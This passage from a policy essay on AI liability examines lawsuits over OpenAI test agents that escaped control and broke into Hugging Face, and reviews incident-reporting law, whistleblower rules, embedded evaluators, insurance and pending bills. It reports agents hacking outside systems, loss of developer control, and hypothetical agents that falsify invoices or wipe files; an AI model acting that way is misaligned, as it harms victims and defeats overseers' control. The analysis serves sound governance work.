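OpenAI's earlier reports answer some of California's points. They attribute the break-in to a rare combination of events, including previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI switched off safeguards for the tests to measure its models' full abilities and decide what protection customers would need. The complaint says that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while the technical report says that OpenAI's own alert began the investigation. Both may be partly right, because Hugging Face's information confirmed the connection.

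OpenAI's argument about other developers is true, but it would be only a partial defense in a negligence case, because courts can find a whole industry careless. OpenAI's reports support part of California's case, since they confirm that staff saw agents on the internet in May and let a test continue in June. The reports don't establish how serious the 80 or more incidents were. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it should not have visited.

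The penalties could vary widely depending on how the court counts violations. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the figure would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how it tests models could cost OpenAI more than the smaller sum.

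These four cases are a poor test of liability in the strict sense, because governments or advocacy groups brought them, not Hugging Face or another organization the agents had hacked. California does, however, ask the court to restore money that people and organizations lost. The two suits over loss of control also came after OpenAI's pauses and its decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. The suits could have influenced those decisions only if OpenAI expected to be sued, which is plausible after the attorneys general's letter in August.

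### Candor and lawsuits

VandeHei and Allen argue in *AI's existential legal crisis* (Axios, October 2, 2026) that candor by AI companies is "good for safety but terrible for litigation," because honest warnings help plaintiffs prove that a company knew about a danger. They expect companies' lawyers to push hard for milder language. They also give the counterargument that a developer can use its warnings to show that it took the risks seriously and tried to reduce them.

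The November lawsuits show that the concern is realistic. California uses nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company could foresee one. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Warnings are a better defense when a company can also show what it did about them. OpenAI could point to its monitoring software, but would then have to explain why the software was not running on the July tests.

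Lawyers can't remove every warning, because American securities law requires companies to tell investors about major risks. Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share offering that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Omitting the warning could have led to shareholder lawsuits. The nonprofits quoted the warning in their complaint.

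So far, OpenAI has published more since the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company had given few details and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions while other AI executives pressed for more details. OpenAI gave a public presentation on August 5 and published its technical report three weeks later. It published its report on Astra's poor safety work after the Axios article and the eight states' lawsuits. Two days after California sued, it published a description of its safety procedures that included a section on disclosing incidents. It has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

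This evidence covers only a few months at one company under unusual scrutiny. A company can also publish more reports and still withhold the worst incidents. If California's allegation is correct, OpenAI has withheld details of many of the 80 or more incidents, and outsiders can't judge whether the published ones are typical. OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote directly, though METR says this was to protect intellectual property.

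OpenAI has disclosed more about its models' actions than about its employees' decisions. Its technical report dates some of the agents' actions to the hour but doesn't explain why the on-call team thought the June test could continue. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the blog post OpenAI published the same day says they "should have." OpenAI may not have had a legal reason for the different wording, but the blog post's version would be much more useful to a plaintiff trying to prove negligence.

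## Rules that could reward stopping and reporting

Some supporters of liability accept that a firm's honest reports can help plaintiffs. They argue that liability works only when other rules make hiding a danger more expensive for the firm than stopping.

Suppose a company learns that its product has already hurt people. If it reports the danger, it gives up the profit S by stopping and owes its past victims D. If it keeps quiet, it pays only if the truth comes out, which has probability t, but it then owes a penalty P for hiding as well as the damages. Leaving aside any new victims, reporting is cheaper when

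S + D < t × (D + P)

If S is $20 million, D is $40 million and t is 25 percent, the penalty must be more than $200 million. If t rises to 75 percent, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough. Rules that expose hidden dangers can therefore greatly reduce the penalty needed.

### Heavier damages and lighter ones

Courts could multiply damages to make up for victims who never trace their losses, for example by four if only a quarter of victims win. A company deciding whether to release a product would then expect to pay about as much as if every victim had traced their losses and won.

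The same multiplier makes a company that already knows about a danger less willing to admit it. In the example, reporting would cost $180 million, while silence would cost an expected $40 million before any penalty for hiding the danger. The penalty needed to make reporting cheaper would rise from $200 million to $560 million. Weil's punitive damages for near misses could similarly discourage reporting.

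Ben-Shahar proposes the opposite, reducing liability after a recall so that stopping costs the company less. In the earlier example based on his model, 80 percent of harmed past customers could collect without a recall, and all of them could after one. If courts cut those customers' damages by 20 percent after a recall, the company would owe them the same total either way, and the distortion would disappear. But a court would have to know the 80 percent figure, and people with genuine injuries would receive less. A company that had hidden the danger for years would also get the discount, unless courts limited it to prompt recalls.

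The two remedies can work together if the heavier damages apply only to companies that hide a danger. In the earlier example of a company whose staff commit ten frauds a year, monitoring halved the frauds but raised the expected bill from $2 million to $3 million. Suppose the fine becomes $3 million for a hidden fraud and stays at $1 million for a reported one. The company then expects to pay $6 million if it doesn't monitor, $9 million if it monitors and hides the results, and $5 million if it monitors and reports everything.

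American federal sentencing guidelines already reduce criminal fines for companies that promptly report their own crimes. Civil juries have no such guidelines, so a company that tells customers its AI bookkeeping agent falsified their invoices can't know how much credit a jury would give it for telling them.

### Keeping later fixes out of court

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also reduces the legal risk of stopping. If a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the victim can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. For example, if a developer adds an approval step after its agent wipes a customer's files, the customer can't use that change to prove the developer was negligent.

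The protection has several gaps:

- It covers only steps taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If a developer fixes a model in June, a customer hurt in May can't use the fix as proof of a defect, but a customer hurt in July by an old copy can.
- A lawyer can still use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies this.
- Many federal courts apply the rule to repairs but not to the investigations that lead to them. OpenAI might keep a jury from hearing that it now monitors its hacking tests, but it would have more trouble excluding its technical report.
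- State courts have their own rules. In *Ault*, the 1974 vehicle case, California's supreme court allowed evidence of a later fix in a strict liability claim.

Rule 407 also doesn't prevent a recall from alerting past victims, so it is probably more useful for quiet engineering changes than for public withdrawals.

### Duties to report

A duty to report makes it illegal to hide misbehavior even when no victim suspects anything, so it can help when the tracing condition isn't met. It can also help bad news reach decision-makers, because someone senior usually has to approve the report.

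Congress created one of the most detailed reporting duties in 2000, after deaths involving Firestone tires. Under the TREAD Act, large carmakers regularly send NHTSA, the auto safety regulator, data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so that it can look for patterns before anyone has proved a defect. A person who deliberately misleads NHTSA about a defect that kills or seriously injures someone can go to prison for up to 15 years. The act protects people from that criminal penalty if they correct a false or missing report within a reasonable time and did not know, when they broke the rule, that it would lead to death or serious injury.

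Carmakers still failed to report. Honda left out 1,729 claims of death or injury over about 11 years and agreed in 2015 to pay $70 million. A report also helps only if somebody at the agency understands it, and NHTSA missed the pattern in its own data on GM's Cobalt.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest equivalent for AI. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from in-house use of their models, which product liability doesn't cover.

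SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the break-in.

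The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. In the earlier example, delaying an update for six weeks cost a developer $75 million. A $1 million penalty wouldn't change that decision even if the developer was certain to pay it.

There is no general federal equivalent. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out at a Senate hearing that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their most advanced models (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). On October 9, a White House task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." But the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*), and such a statement does not create a penalty.

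Mandatory reporting can also discourage testing, as Polinsky and Shavell's model shows. A reporting law therefore needs a duty to test, but there is no agreed standard for adequate testing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found that SB 53 and Europe's AI Act call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. A developer could comply by running a shallow test and have little to report.

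### Protection for those who report

Aviation collects reports of mistakes that nobody else noticed. Since 1976, NASA, which can't punish pilots, has kept a database of confidential reports with the names removed. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Trout and colleagues propose a similar voluntary database for AI at the federal standards agency, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

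This would help developers learn about misbehavior that first appeared at another company. But pilots are protected from a regulator, and AI developers also worry about private lawsuits. To remove that worry, Congress would have to keep the reports from victims' lawyers, who might then lose their best evidence. A compromise would protect the report itself but not the underlying test results and logs, so that a company couldn't hide a document by attaching it to a report.

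Whistleblower rules protect employees instead of the company. They can help get warnings to the people who order recalls, which GM failed to do. They also make it more likely that the company will be found out. If ten employees know about a hidden test result and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 40 percent. If better protection raises each person's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 89 percent.

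Paying whistleblowers can help too. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were slow to recall faulty engines. SB 53 has no such reward. It bans retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its main protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so a salesperson who saw an alarming customer complaint might not qualify.

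A company can respond to whistleblower protection by telling fewer employees about the result. If only two know, the chance that somebody reports it falls from 89 percent to 36 percent, even with the better protection. Lawyers already restrict who sees the findings after cyberattacks. A whistleblower law could therefore make it harder for engineers to learn what went wrong, unless the company also has a duty to investigate and keep records.

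### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with access to a developer's systems can look for misbehavior that the developer would rather not find, and can take a warning past a manager who ignores it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff from the evaluator METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

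OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These agreements go further than METR's six days at OpenAI after the break-in because they let evaluators see problems before an incident. The agreements could also make it harder for a company to tell a jury that it didn't know about a danger. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, METR has no power to stop a release. A developer can also keep an awkward project outside an agreement's scope or decline to renew the agreement.

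Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, asked Congress to require embedded evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Apollo could gain business from such a rule, but a legal requirement would fix an important weakness in the voluntary agreements, since a company with something to hide is the most likely to withdraw.

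### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that a company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $1 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the uninsured developer only $5 million on average, because it can't lose more than $1 billion. If the law requires the developer to buy $10 billion of coverage, and the insurer prices the risk accurately, the safeguard cuts the premium by about $50 million.

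If the insurer can't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, the safeguard doesn't affect the premium, and insurance weakens the developer's incentive to adopt it. Trout and colleagues think insurers now misprice much of the risk. Most of it falls under "silent coverage," ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI agents. In surveys they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

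Insurers are starting to exclude AI from their coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to remove generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives a business a reason to avoid a risky agent, because the business would have to pay for any accident itself. It also leaves victims with less to collect from a small company. A law requiring coverage that no insurer would sell would in effect ban the product.

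Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030. They also suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before settling a major claim, which would discourage firms from investigating without writing anything down. Many in the group work in insurance and would benefit from a larger market.

Even billions would not cover the worst disasters. For those, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, with government support for losses beyond what it could cover. American nuclear reactor operators have a similar arrangement. They must buy private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that cover, all of them contribute to a shared fund. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. An AI mutual would also give developers a financial reason to inspect each other, though they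 are competitors with trade secrets to protect.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Businesses can't claim, and neither can people whose only loss is financial, so the directive doesn't cover many of the small failures of office agents.

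The directive does more to help victims trace harm to its cause than to raise damages. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies therefore gain less from keeping poor records. But the directive also lists a recall among the facts a court should consider when deciding whether a product was defective. Although a recall doesn't create a presumption of defect, this moves Europe away from the American rule against using later fixes to prove a defect.

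In the United States, the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate." But existing law has gaps. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent chose the target itself. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that possibly nobody would be liable.

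None of the main federal proposals is law:

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Treat AI systems as products and allow federal claims over defects | Introduced September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | House discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Require the most advanced developers to design against catastrophic risks | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
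| AI Agent Accountability Act | Create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Make developers liable for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care | House discussion draft, October 2026 |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, written by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking statute and set separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Because "should have known" is enough, a developer couldn't escape liability by never testing its agent. The bill also seems to cover damage by unreleased models, as at Hugging Face. But it concerns only hacking, so it probably wouldn't cover a bookkeeping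 agent that falsified invoices inside its own customer's system.

Representative Lori Trahan's broader CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Strict liability would close the gap that Weil sees in negligence law, where a developer owes nothing for harm that no known precaution could have prevented. Strict liability would also give developers a stronger reason to hold back an unpredictable agent. On its own, though, it would not help victims discover what happened, and larger potential damages would give developers more reason to hide it.

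The Senate draft would come closest to the permits that restrained driverless car companies. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the government could block the release of an unsafe model, and that the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions. As with Cruise, the power to block a product would also give companies a strong reason to keep bad news from the regulator.

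The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as someone using a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon. Depending on the wording, this could weaken SB 53 before any federal system had been shown to work. In late September, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

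Trahan's other proposal, the Great American AI Act, was drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would also override some state laws, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would make several state duties national. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) lists reports to federal and state regulators, whistleblower protections, and civil penalties. This draft may do more than the CLAIM Act to keep firms from hiding misbehavior, although it gives victims fewer ways to sue.

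### The case against wider liability

Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the White House's 2025 AI plan, is among the best-known critics of broad liability for AI developers. He worries that courts would regulate a general-purpose technology through scattered lawsuits, after the fact and without clear standards. Developers might then restrict useful products to avoid unpredictable verdicts. This can happen, as it did when some medical implant suppliers left the market in the 1990s.

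Supporters answer that liability leaves companies free to choose how to make a product safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* makes this argument for the AI LEAD Act, which does not prescribe particular steps. Wider liability might also encourage some customers to use AI. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption because of possible errors. But a developer captures only part of the benefit of a very useful system, so making the developer pay for all the harm could still keep some good products off the market.

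The complaint about unclear standards is harder to answer. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the AI LEAD Act would allow claims over a "manifestly unreasonable" design without expressly defining the term. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what care was reasonable, but they must still decide what caused the harm and, under many product rules, whether the product was defective. Courts have made vague standards more precise in other industries, but only over many years and after many people were injured.

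Ball instead proposes, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that government authorize private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joined would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. The scheme would give it a clearer standard and a reason to accept inspection. But certifiers might compete by being lenient, because developers would choose among them. The protection would also do little for a developer whose agent misbehaved without customer misuse, so liability for misaligned AI would largely remain.

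Open models raise a separate problem because anyone can download them, and the developer can't then monitor, update or recall every copy. In a 2024 essay, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball argued that an earlier state bill would in practice outlaw new open models by making developers responsible for what other people did with them. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged lawmakers not to ban open models, which they think improve defense and transparency.

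The European directive partly addresses this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable. Supporters of liability can also reply that a developer should be more careful before releasing something it can never withdraw. But open models help victims, whose lawyers can test the old version without asking the developer for a copy.

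Critics of liability can still support rules against hiding misbehavior. In 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worries far more than Ball about losing control of AI, called in *Time* for developers to disclose more about their models' abilities and safety, and for legal protection for whistleblowers. Those rules would make hiding misbehavior harder whether or not Congress changed developers' liability to victims.
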